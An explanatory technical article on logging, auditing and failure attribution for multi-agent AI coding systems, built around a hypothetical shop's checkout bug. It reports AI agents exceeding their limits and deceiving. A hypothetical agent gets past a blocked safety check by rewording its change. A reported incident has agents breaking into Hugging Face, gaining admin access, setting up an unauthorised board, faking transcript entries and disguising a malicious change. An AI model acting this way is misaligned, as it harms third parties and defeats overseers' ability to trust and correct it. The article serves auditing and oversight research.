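Suppose the currency coder later tidies checkout.py and splits the faulty line in two without changing what it does. `git blame` would attribute both halves to the currency coder's commit. Git can skip formatting-only commits, but someone has to list them. Agent Trace would have two records for the same code, both with the type "ai", since "mixed" doesn't cover a line that two agents edited. An investigator with both versions could still see that the cache coder chose to store prices by product number. If the currency coder had changed that choice while tidying, it would be fairer to call the currency coder the author of the new behaviour.

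Squashing combines several commits into one. If the cache coder wrote the function and a testing agent wrote its tests, the squashed commit could have a trailer for each agent but wouldn't show which agent wrote which lines. If the person who squashes the commits leaves out the trailers, the message won't mention either agent. Rebasing, which moves commits onto a newer version of the code, usually keeps the author's name but gives each commit a new ID. An Agent Trace record that refers to 7d3e0a1 would then point to a commit that is no longer on the branch.

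To avoid this, *agentdiff 0.1.25* identifies each record by its own number and treats the commit ID as extra information. Its developers claim that the number survives squashing and rebasing. Even if it does, the tool still has to match the record to the right lines. If the rebase puts 20 new lines at the top of checkout.py, the cache coder's function moves from lines 12–17 to lines 32–37.

Agent Trace can also include a content hash, a short value calculated from the text, which helps to follow code that moves between files (Morph, *Agent Trace*). The hash still matches if an agent copies the cache function unchanged into another file, but not if the agent renames `stored` to `saved`, even though the design is still the cache coder's. Two agents can also independently write the same short function, so a matching hash can wrongly attribute one agent's code to the other.

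### Shell commands and shared commits

An agent can change a file without using an editing tool, for example by running a shell command that replaces a word throughout the repository. A program that records only calls to the editing tool would miss these changes. Comparing the files before and after each command would catch them, and this works well if the agent has its own copy of the files. But if several sub-agents share one set of files, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, another agent may save an edit while the command is running, and the comparison would attribute both changes to the agent that ran the command.

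Parent agents cause a similar problem when they commit their sub-agents' work. Suppose both coders edit files in one folder and the planning agent then commits everything. If a program creates the authorship record during the commit, it may link every line to the planning agent's conversation. A record made during each edit would link the lines to the right coder, if each coder has its own session.

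### Recognising unlabelled work

Researchers have tried to identify agents' work by combining several signs. *From AI Coding Agents to Engineering Provenance and Human Responsibility* (2026) reports on a survey in which Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million Git repositories for agents' configuration files, telltale commit messages, author names and known bot accounts. In one snapshot, the four methods together found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching for bot accounts alone found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The true share could be even lower, because the total omits commits that left none of these signs.

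Codex made most of the agents' pull requests in a separate dataset but hardly appeared among the commits in this survey, so someone who counted only commits would conclude that few people use it.

A second study in the same article, by Ghaleb, tested whether an agent can be identified by its style. He measured 41 features of the messages, structure and code in 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents. A classifier then identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines the share of the classifier's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds, and 100% is perfect. Codex was recognisable mainly by its multiline commit messages, while Claude Code was recognisable by its code, including the share of conditional statements.

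This result is impressive, but it answers a narrower question than the shop's. Every pull request came from one of the five agents, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would separate agents from humans. Guessing "Codex" every time would also have been right about 65% of the time, based on Xu and colleagues' count of 21,799 Codex pull requests out of 33,596 in what appears to be nearly the same collection. A user could probably weaken the strongest clue by telling Codex to write one-line messages.

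The classifier also identifies products, not individual agents, and overlapping pull requests from agents usually come from the same product. If the cache coder and the currency coder were both Codex agents, the classifier could correctly label both changes "Codex" without showing which agent wrote the faulty line.

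## What a log must contain and when it can be trusted

Nobody at the shop was watching when the deployment agent turned on the price cache just after midnight, so the shop needs evidence. Evidence here means a record that lets someone who wasn't present establish what happened. A log is good evidence only if it contains the right facts and the shop has reason to believe them.

Logging means recording events as they occur. Monitoring means watching events and reacting while there is still time, for example with an alarm that goes off when the average payment for a product drops. Auditing means later reconstructing what happened from the surviving records, comparing it with the rules and working out who was involved. A company can log a great deal and have excellent alarms but still fail an audit, because the entries that help engineers keep a shop running may leave out who requested or approved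 a change.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that a system of agents can be accountable only if it is auditable, meaning that it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. This follows almost directly from their definitions, since they define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system kept the rules and to assign responsibility. Their account of what the evidence must cover is more useful.

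### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a rule, r is who was responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from changes. Each part has its own condition, and a log can fail any one of them while meeting the other four.

Action recoverability requires enough detail to reconstruct each action that matters. Suppose the settings service logs that the deployment agent changed something at 00:00:14, but not which setting or its new value. The shop can see that a change happened but not that it concerned the cache. The researchers therefore measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, separately from fidelity, the share of necessary fields that survive for each action. If the agents made 20 changes and the log has an entry for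 each, but every entry contains only one of the four necessary fields, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened around an action, such as failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers. The deployment agent might have tried to turn on the cache at 23:50, been blocked by a safety check, and succeeded ten minutes later by describing the change differently. A log of only successful changes would have a complete entry for 00:00:14 but no record of the blocked attempt. Nian and colleagues admit that their measure can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest logging the start and end of each step separately, so that a review with a start but no end would reveal a gap.

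Policy checkability requires a log to contain what an auditor needs to apply a particular rule. For example, if a shop forbids changes to live settings during a sale, an auditor can't check that rule from a log that records every detail of a change but not when sales began and ended.

To trace responsibility, a log must record the whole chain from the agent that acted back to the principal. If the log names the deployment agent but not the planning agent or the user, the shop has identified only one of the three parties. "Responsibility" here means only who acted for whom, so even a complete chain does not show who should bear the loss.

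Evidence integrity protects the other four. If the log is an ordinary database table, anyone with the administrator's password could replace "deployment agent" with "cache coder", and the shop, relying on an otherwise sound record, would blame the wrong agent.

### When one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

Suppose the shop has a rule that a person must approve any change to a setting that affects prices. The log shows that no person approved turning on the cache, but it has no field for whether a setting affects prices. An auditor therefore can't tell from the log whether the shop broke the rule.

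Nian and colleagues treat this as a third possible outcome, "undecidable", which they write as ⊥. Let F_π be the set of fields that rule π requires, S_π the steps that could help decide it, and F̂(s) the fields that the log L preserves about step s. Their proposition is:

If some f ∈ F_π is missing from F̂(s) for every s ∈ S_π, then π(L) = ⊥.

The number of entries makes no difference. A million entries without the price field are as useless for this rule as one.

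The proposition is slightly too strong, because its proof assumes that a verdict needs every field the rule mentions. If the log had shown that a person approved the switch, the shop would have complied with the rule whether or not the cache affects prices, and the missing field wouldn't have mattered. The result holds only if "required" means that no verdict is possible without the field. It also covers only what can be determined from the log, and someone at the shop could read checkout.py and see that the cache affects prices.

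A company should therefore write its rules before it decides what to log. This works for rules that software can check mechanically, the only kind the researchers consider. It helps much less with a rule like "don't surprise the customer".

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log from 0 to 3.

| Level | Protection | If someone edits the entry for the cache |
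|---|---|---|
| 0: none | An ordinary file or database table | Nobody can tell |
| 1: append-only | The system refuses to delete or reorder entries | Nothing in the entries themselves reveals the edit |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry has a hash that depends on the entry before it | The stored hashes no longer match |
| 3: signed | Entries or groups of entries have a digital signature | An outsider can detect the edit without trusting the shop's system |

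A small hash chain is easy to work out by hand. Each agent has a digit (1 for the planning agent, 2 for the cache coder, 3 for the reviewing agent, 4 for the deployment agent), and so does each action (1 for writing the cache, 2 for approving it, 3 for turning it on). Together, the agent's digit and the action's digit form a two-digit code for each entry. Multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the entry's code and keeping the last two digits gives the entry's hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

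| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache coder wrote the cache | 21 | 7 × 0 + 21 = 21 | 21 |
| Reviewing agent approved it | 32 | 7 × 21 + 32 = 179 | 79 |
| Deployment agent turned it on | 43 | 7 × 79 + 43 = 596 | 96 |

Suppose someone changes the approval so that it appears to come from the planning agent. The code becomes 12, so the hash should be 59 (from 7 × 21 + 12 = 159). The log still has 79, which exposes the edit. If the forger also replaces 79 with 59, the last entry's hash should be 56 (from 7 × 59 + 43 = 456), but the log has 96.

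A patient forger can replace that too, making the whole chain consistent again. A hash chain stored in one place catches only a forger who can't or doesn't recalculate it, so the shop needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach. If another company's records show that hash as 96, a chain that ends in 56 is clearly wrong. The outside copy also protects against a simpler forgery, deleting the last entry, which would leave a valid chain of two entries ending in 79.

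Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The toy version has only 100 possible hashes, so a forger could easily find different entries whose final hash is also 96.

The shop signs the latest hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the secret key can't sign 56. But an agent that can read the key can sign anything, and a signature doesn't show that an entry is true. If the deployment agent falsely reports that it only looked at the cache setting, and the report is logged without being checked, the chain will preserve the false entry. Signing an old log doesn't help much either, because the signature can't rule out earlier edits.

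Among the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had any cryptographic protection for their records.

### Three tests of whether audits are feasible

The researchers support their position with three studies, all of tools they developed themselves. They acknowledge that independent replication would make the case stronger.

Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit, a program that examines code without running it, to scan six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept a model's input without checking it. The researchers argue that projects with such basic faults are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan didn't measure logging, and a project with poor security can still keep detailed logs. The count may also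 include many false alarms, since only 134 of the findings were in the highest confidence tier. When the team used a later version of the program to scan the assistant OpenClaw, an automatic filter classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions.

The study of Aegis is more convincing. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time a person takes to approve a call. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay would not be noticeable. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers selected, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records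 identify the agent that made the call but not the full chain of delegation above it.

Nian and colleagues argue that records are needed even though Aegis can block harmful actions, because an allowed action still needs a trace, and so does a person's decision to override a block. The shop's loss supports their argument, since Aegis would probably have allowed the cache switch and the shop would have needed the record.

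The last study addresses lost logs with a method that slightly alters each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, however, they reported an "agent-level" score of only 21.5–24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. They don't explain how these results fit together. If the lower score is the share of correct answers, it is close to what random guessing among four to six agents would achieve. The other methods' scores suggest that the test was harder than choosing among four to six agents, but the result is difficult to interpret.

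The agents must use the keys while they write, so the method can't help a company that didn't plan for lost logs beforehand. It might show which coder wrote a paragraph of a joint report, but not who turned on the cache.

Nian and colleagues haven't yet done a complete audit of any one system against all five conditions. They leave each company to decide how complete a log must be to pass.

### What the common formats record

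OpenTelemetry's traces consist of spans, each of which is an entry for one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as it stood in April 2026, defines one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. The span for the cache coder might include these fields:

```
gen_ai.operation.name:       invoke_agent
gen_ai.provider.name:        openai
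gen_ai.agent.name:           Cache Coder
gen_ai.agent.version:        1.0.0
gen_ai.conversation.id:      conv_51
gen_ai.request.model:        example-model-1
gen_ai.usage.input_tokens:   8200
gen_ai.usage.output_tokens:  1150
```

Only the first two fields are always required. The agent's name, for instance, appears only if the application supplies it. Optional fields can record the messages the agent received and sent, but a developer has to switch them on, and OpenTelemetry warns that they probably contain personal data. By default, then, the shop would learn which model the cache coder used and how much text it produced, but not what the planning agent had asked for.

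The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions define no field for who delegated the work, what the agent had permission to do or who approved it. They suit an engineer who wants to know why a run was slow or expensive. A company can add its own fields, but another company's software may not recognize them. The format is also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

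PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is stronger on delegation. It describes history in terms of entities (such as a file), activities (such as an edit) and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. One of its standard relations states that one agent acted on behalf of another, and can name the activity in question. In simplified form, the shop could write:

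```
actedOnBehalfOf(deployment-agent, planning-agent, switch-cache)
```

PROV gives companies a common vocabulary, but somebody still has to produce the statements. It has no ready-made terms for an approval, a refused request or the limits of a permission, and it doesn't prevent anyone from writing a false statement or changing a statement later.

Newer proposals focus more on integrity. Nian and colleagues describe a 2026 audit-trail format by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian that uses hash-chained, append-only records and identifies who did what. However, it covers events in a model's life cycle, such as the start of a training round or the end of a deployment, and not tool calls, retries or work that one agent passes to another. The shop's record would therefore be well protected but have no entry for the cache.

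### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI then let outsiders examine the evidence.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions with the company, which could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data.

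They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can easily miss agents that used the board but took no part in the attack. OpenAI later supplied a larger set from agents that had used the board.

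To test how complete the evidence was, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them. It checked the method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. Because the other times are estimates, the order of events in the report may be slightly wrong in places.

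About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. METR found only small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out others that were better hidden. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July its agents had gained administrator access to the systems that stored it. METR thinks it's unlikely that agents changed or deleted messages, but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had kept a daily hash of the board somewhere the agents couldn't reach, it could have checked the older messages in minutes.

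The greatest difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the team couldn't have done the work in the time they had without agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the team sometimes didn't notice for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, their analysis didn't make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators on purpose.

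According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had proposed a broader kind of investigation that could take weeks or months and would also examine whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour.

### Reconstructing the checkout from eight entries

The shop's case is much smaller. Suppose it has collected these entries, where D1 to D5 are delegations:

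| No. | Time (UTC) | Who | Delegation | Action | Object | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 Oct, 13:58 | User | D1 | Instructed | Planning agent | "Speed up the checkout" |
| 2 | 6 Oct, 14:00 | Planning agent | D2, from D1 | Instructed | Cache coder | "Store prices once calculated" |
| 3 | 6 Oct, 14:01 | Planning agent | D3, from D1 | Instructed | Currency coder | "Make prices depend on the visitor's currency" |
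| 4 | 6 Oct, 14:20 | Cache coder | D2 | Committed | checkout.py | Commit 7d3e0a1 |
| 5 | 6 Oct, 14:32 | Currency coder | D3 | Committed | pricing.py | Commit 4c81f2e |
| 6 | 6 Oct, 15:05 | Reviewing agent | D4, from D1 | Approved | Both commits | Tests passed |
| 7 | 7 Oct, 00:00 | Deployment agent | D5, from D1 | Changed | Price cache | Off to on |
| 8 | 7 Oct, 00:06 | Checkout program | None | Charged | Order 8841 | 100 dollars, price from cache |

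The log is easiest to read from the bottom up. Order 8841 used a cached price. The deployment agent had turned the cache on six minutes earlier, under a delegation from the checkout task. The shop can look up the code in the two commits and find the conflict between them. Entry 3 also shows that the planning agent ordered the currency change under a request that was only about speed.

If one column disappears and the others remain, the shop loses the answer to a different question each time.

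| Missing column | What the shop can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Time | How long the cache had been on, and so which orders to check |
| Who | Which agent turned on the cache |
| Delegation | Whether the agent turned on the cache for the checkout task or another one |
| Action | Whether the reviewing agent approved the commits or rejected them |
| Object | Which setting the deployment agent turned on |
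| Detail | What the planning agent told each coder, and what the customer paid |

Without times, the shop would have no reliable way to put the entries in order, because they would come from several sources: the planning agent's product, Git, the settings service and the checkout. The numbering would still give the order of events if a single program had written the whole log.

Other losses can be partly repaired. Without the names, the shop could still work out who made commit 7d3e0a1, because the commit was made under D2 and entry 2 shows that D2 went to the cache coder. It couldn't identify the deployment agent this way, because no entry records the handover of D5. Recording every handover in its own entry would give the shop a second way to identify each agent.

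Even the complete table leaves gaps. It doesn't record what each delegation permitted, so the shop can't tell whether the deployment agent was authorised to turn on the cache. It also doesn't show that the correct price was 108 dollars. To establish that, the shop needs the price list as it stood that night. The table also omits the visitor who first viewed the product in euros, which put 100 in the cache. That visitor may never have bought anything, and few shops log every product view in detail, so the shop has to infer the visit from the code and the wrong price.

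### Practices for a user and for an organisation

Someone who works alone with a few coding agents can get most of the benefit without special software:

- Use a separate session and branch for each task, and save the original request.
- Commit one agent's work before another agent edits the same files.
- Copy session logs and commits to a place where the agents can't write. Git already chains its commits, because each commit ID is a hash that covers the ID of the commit before it. A note of the latest ID, kept elsewhere, will expose any later change to the earlier history.
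- Search a log for passwords and keys before sending it to anyone, including the maker of the agent.

An organisation has more people to satisfy and usually more than one company's agents:

- List the rules that an auditor will have to check, then choose the fields.
- Let the gateway and the services write the log, and don't rely on agents' reports of their own actions. Agents shouldn't be able to change the log or read the signing key.
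- Record refusals, retries, approvals and handovers as well as successful changes.
- Sign entries in batches and send the latest hash to someone outside.
- Agree with other companies on shared identifiers, on how long each side keeps its records and on who may see them after an incident.
- Every month, pick a few live changes at random and have someone who wasn't involved trace each one to a request. This costs a few hours and finds missing fields before they matter.

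Storage is the smallest cost. Mishra and Sharad measured an average of 588 bytes for records with delegation identifiers. At that size, a million tool calls a day would take up about 215 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Full transcripts need far more space, but the main expense is reading them, as METR's bill for six days shows.

A log detailed enough for an audit can contain customers' data and a minute-by-minute account of an employee's work, which makes privacy hard to protect. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, blacking out sensitive parts, encrypting them or keeping only hashes of them, but they haven't shown which methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

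Integrity and privacy can also conflict. If a customer asks the shop to delete their name, removing it from an old entry breaks the hash chain. The shop can avoid this by keeping the text of each entry in a separate store and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain, although nobody will be able to read that entry again. The shop should add a long random value to the text before hashing it and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a likely name, hash it and check whether the result matches the hash in the chain.

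Tool calls often contain passwords and access tokens, so a thief who obtains a log of complete calls can gain the same access as the agents. Before it writes an entry, the gateway should replace each secret with a label such as "settings key 7". An auditor can then see which credential an agent used, which wouldn't be possible if the secret were simply deleted, and a thief can't use the label to log in. Short-lived tokens limit the damage from any secret that the gateway misses.

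## Which agent's step caused a failure

The shop's log shows who turned on the price cache, but not which agent caused the 8-dollar loss. An agent can act without causing a failure. For example, the sale banner that the deployment agent turned on the same night did not affect the price. An agent can also help cause a failure by leaving something undone. The reviewing agent changed no code or settings, but if it had rejected the two price changes, the customer would have paid the right price.

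Failure attribution is what researchers call the search for the agent and step that caused a failure. They mostly use counterfactual tests, which compare what happened with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

### Correcting one step at a time

The usual definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), in which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of agents. A step is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, put this into a formula. Let τ be the failed run, with Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. Let τ̃ᵢ be the run as it would have gone if the agent at step i had acted correctly and everything later had followed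 from that. Then

Δᵢ(τ) = 1 if Z(τ̃ᵢ) = 0, and Δᵢ(τ) = 0 otherwise.

Several steps can pass this test, so the rule picks the earliest:

i* = min { i : Δᵢ(τ) = 1 }

The agent that acted at step i* gets the blame. In the checkout, at least five steps are candidates:

| Time | Step | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Planning agent instructs the cache coder | Ask it to store the currency with each price |
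| 14:20 | Cache coder commits its change | Store the currency with each price |
| 14:32 | Currency coder commits its change | Keep `price` in euros and convert the amount at payment |
| 15:05 | Reviewing agent approves both changes | Try the cache with two currencies, then reject the changes |
| 00:00 | Deployment agent turns on the cache | Leave it off |

Correcting either coder's change would have removed the fault. Between the two coders, the rule picks the cache coder because that coder committed first. If the currency coder had committed at 14:10, the rule would have picked the currency coder instead, even though the code and the loss would have been the same.

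Picking the earliest step makes sense when later mistakes follow from earlier ones. If one agent misreads a price list and three others use its figure, a developer should start with the misreading. But neither coder's change followed from the other's, so the order of their commits doesn't show which of them went wrong.

To apply the formula, an investigator must also know what the correct action would have been. The cache coder's function was correct for the program at that time, when every price was in euros. The planning agent's instruction 20 minutes earlier, "Store prices once calculated", left out the currency. If that omission counts as a mistake, the blame falls on the planning agent rather than either coder.

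Whether the last correction in the table counts depends on how the shop defines success. With the cache off, everyone pays the right price, but the checkout is no faster and the user's request is still unmet.

It is also hard to test a correction by running the task again, because a model can act differently each time. Suppose the shop repeats the whole task ten times without changing anything, and the loss occurs in six of the runs. One successful run after a correction would then be little evidence that the correction worked, since four of the ten runs succeeded without it. The shop would have to repeat the corrected run several times too and compare the failure rates.

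### The last chance to catch a mistake

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, propose a different rule as part of TraceElephant, a newer collection of failed runs. They look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. In the notation above, with τ≤t for the run up to and including step t, and c for anything that could follow it, the step is

t* = min { t : Z(τ≤t followed by c) = 1 for every possible c }

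They add that a mistake is still recoverable while a later agent has the job of catching it. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to check facts misses it. Under their rule, the verifier is responsible for the failure.

In the checkout example, this rule attributes the failure to the reviewing agent. Both price changes were in place by 14:32, but the reviewing agent could still have rejected them. It approved them at 15:05.

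The formula doesn't quite identify the reviewing agent's step as the cause. After the approval, the deployment agent could still have left the cache off, or someone could have turned it off again before the first dollar visitor arrived. Because the loss was still avoidable, the formula, read literally, places the failure at midnight or later. To trace it to the reviewing agent, an investigator has to ignore ways the loss could have been avoided by luck and count only those that were some agent's job, a distinction the formula doesn't include.

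The result therefore depends heavily on the instructions each agent received. The log entry for the review is just "Tests passed". If the planning agent had asked the reviewing agent only to confirm that the tests passed, the reviewing agent did its job, and no agent was responsible for trying the two changes together. The failure then arguably dates from 14:32, when the currency coder supplied the second change.

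The choice between the rules matters less to a developer than to someone who wants to blame a single agent. Blaming the cache coder would suggest better instructions for coders, and blaming the reviewing agent would suggest a better review, but the developer could well make both changes.

### When no single correction helps

Suppose instead that the shop merged the unfinished cache on purpose and told every agent to keep it off until someone had tested it with dollars. Then no step before midnight was a mistake. At midnight, the deployment agent and a campaign agent preparing the sale each ask the settings service to turn the cache on, and either request alone would be enough to do so.

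| Deployment agent's request | Campaign agent's request | Cache | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | Sent | On | 8 dollars |
| Not sent | Sent | On | 8 dollars |
| Sent | Not sent | On | 8 dollars |
| Not sent | Not sent | Off | None |

The first row shows what happened. The second shows the result of correcting only the deployment agent's step, and the third shows the result of correcting only the campaign agent's step. The shop loses 8 dollars in both cases. No step passes the test for a decisive error, so by that definition the loss has no cause. Chen and colleagues' rule would pick whichever request arrived first, even though the other would have had the same effect a moment later.

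Philosophers and computer scientists knew of this problem long before AI agents. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) defines actual causation in a way that handles it. The definition uses variables and equations to describe a situation. Here, the variables are the two requests and the cache, which is on if at least one request arrives. An event is a cause of an outcome if both happened and if, after a suitable change to other variables, the outcome depends on the event. To test the deployment agent's request, an investigator supposes that the campaign agent sent nothing. The cache would then turn on with the deployment agent's request and stay off without it, so that request is a cause. By the same reasoning, the campaign agent's request is also a cause.

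The definition limits which changes an investigator may suppose, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. These limits matter if the campaign agent checks the setting before it acts. Suppose it finds the cache already on and does nothing, but would have turned it on otherwise. The loss would still have happened without the deployment agent, so the simple test again finds no cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition lets the investigator hold fixed what the campaign agent actually did, which was nothing. The loss then depends only on the deployment agent's request, so the deployment agent alone caused it.

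Under Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition, the cause in the case with two requests is the pair, and each request is part of that cause. This seems closer to how an engineer would describe the event, though either version connects both agents to the loss.

Hana Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) turns the idea into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1)

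where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. For the deployment agent, k is 1, because the campaign agent's request has to go first. Each agent therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With a third agent making the same request, each would have 1/3. If the campaign agent looks first and does nothing, nothing else has to change and the deployment agent's degree is 1.

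Chockler and Halpern illustrate degree of responsibility with a vote. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters for the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing any one of their votes changes the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

The 11 voters' degrees add up to almost 2, so these numbers are not shares of a whole. In the original checkout, correcting either coder's change alone is enough, so each coder has a degree of 1, as does the reviewing agent. The measure distinguishes a case in which every step was necessary from one in which each step was sufficient, but it can't rank the coders or divide 8 dollars between them. It also leaves out what an agent knew or should have known, which Chockler and Halpern treat separately as blame.

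Unlike a switch with two requests, whose equations are obvious, a planning agent has no known equation for how it would respond to a differently worded request. An investigator has to rerun the agent or guess.

### Finding the step in a failed run

Researchers test automatic failure attribution by giving a model the record of a failed run and comparing its answer with one that human experts agreed on. The agent score is the share of runs for which the model identifies the right agent. The step score is the share for which it identifies the exact step, and is usually much lower because one agent may act many times.

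The Who&When dataset contains records of 184 failures, which include what agents wrote but not the full prompts and context they received. According to Chen and colleagues, a model in the original study named the right agent in 51.1–54.3% of cases and the right step in only 12.5–13.5%. They also judge that a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such records. Codex users' records are similarly incomplete when the instructions between agents are encrypted.

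TraceElephant, published in April 2026, used a program placed between the agents and their models to capture everything each agent received and produced. The researchers ran 380 tasks and kept the 220 that failed. An AI agent that could search the full records named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, leaving only the outputs, the scores fell to about 54% and 17%. Removing the inputs alone lowered the step score to 19%, which accounts for most of its drop.

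The model got these scores when it also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the scores were 59.1% and 26.1%. The shop would also lack the correct answer if it had only its log, which doesn't contain the correct price.

The researchers also let the investigating agent restart a run from a suspicious step and try a change. This raised the average step score from 30.3% to 33.3%, which they describe as a 10% improvement. In absolute terms the gain is small, from 67 correct steps out of 220 without reruns to 73 with them.

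Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems Chen and colleagues tested, where a lead agent directs a fixed team. The step score was 8% when the mistake came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, while a late mistake often leaves a clear error or contradiction nearby. A mistake by the checkout's planning agent would be hard to find for the same reason.

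Human experts also disagreed about the answers. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then settled the uncertain cases together, so the step counted as correct in such a test depends partly on their discussion, and a model's choice of a different step may also be reasonable.

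### Results from August to October 2026

Newer models do much better on the original test, Who&When. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave several of them records from it with a plain request to find the mistake (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*). GPT-5.6 Terra had the best score for identifying the faulty step on short runs, which averaged 9 steps, at 52.38%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best step score on long runs, which averaged 29 steps, at 39.29%. Claude Opus 5 had the best scores for identifying the responsible agent, at 66.67% on short runs and 82.14% on long ones.

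The ranking of the models means little because the test sets were small. The percentages imply only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 found the step that caused the failure in 11 of the long runs and Opus 5 found it in 10. The improvement over the 2025 scores is far too large to be explained by chance, but even the best model missed the step in more than half of the long runs.

Zheng and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to identify the faulty step using smaller, openly available models. On short runs, the probe for Qwen 7B was right 47.62% of the time, while the same model's written answers were right at most 14.29% of the time. They conclude that the model contains information about the mistake that doesn't appear in its answer. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on labelled failures,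 unlike the prompted model.

Also in October, Liao and colleagues try to trace how a mistake spreads. Their method starts where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied the information. In the shop, it would start from the 100 dollars on order 8841 and go back to the stored price, the function that stored it and the function that calculated it. A model then goes through those steps in order and marks where something went wrong, where the error was passed on and where an agent corrected it. The method separately looks for loops in which agents repeat the same failed attempt. It ends with at most four candidate causes, and a model judges whether fixing each one would have prevented the failure.

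That last part is a prediction, since the method never reruns the task. When several repairs look sufficient, it chooses between them using rules about roles, such as whether the fault lay in a plan or in its execution. The checkout example would require those rules, which would bring back the disagreement about whose job it was to think of currencies. Liao and colleagues report the best step scores so far on Who&When, beating the previous best by 3.45 percentage points on the 58 long runs, or two runs, and by 4.40 points on the short ones.

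The highest scores come from a different collection of runs. In *ASCon* (August 2026), Jiang, Ran and colleagues trained a specialised model that combines evidence about each step with evidence about the agent that took it. They reported an agent score of 81.01% and a step score of 63.29%, compared with 75.18% and 52.66% for the best earlier method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model, scored 54.30% and 32.66% on the same runs. The specialised model was trained on similar failures, so a company with an unusual set of agents shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

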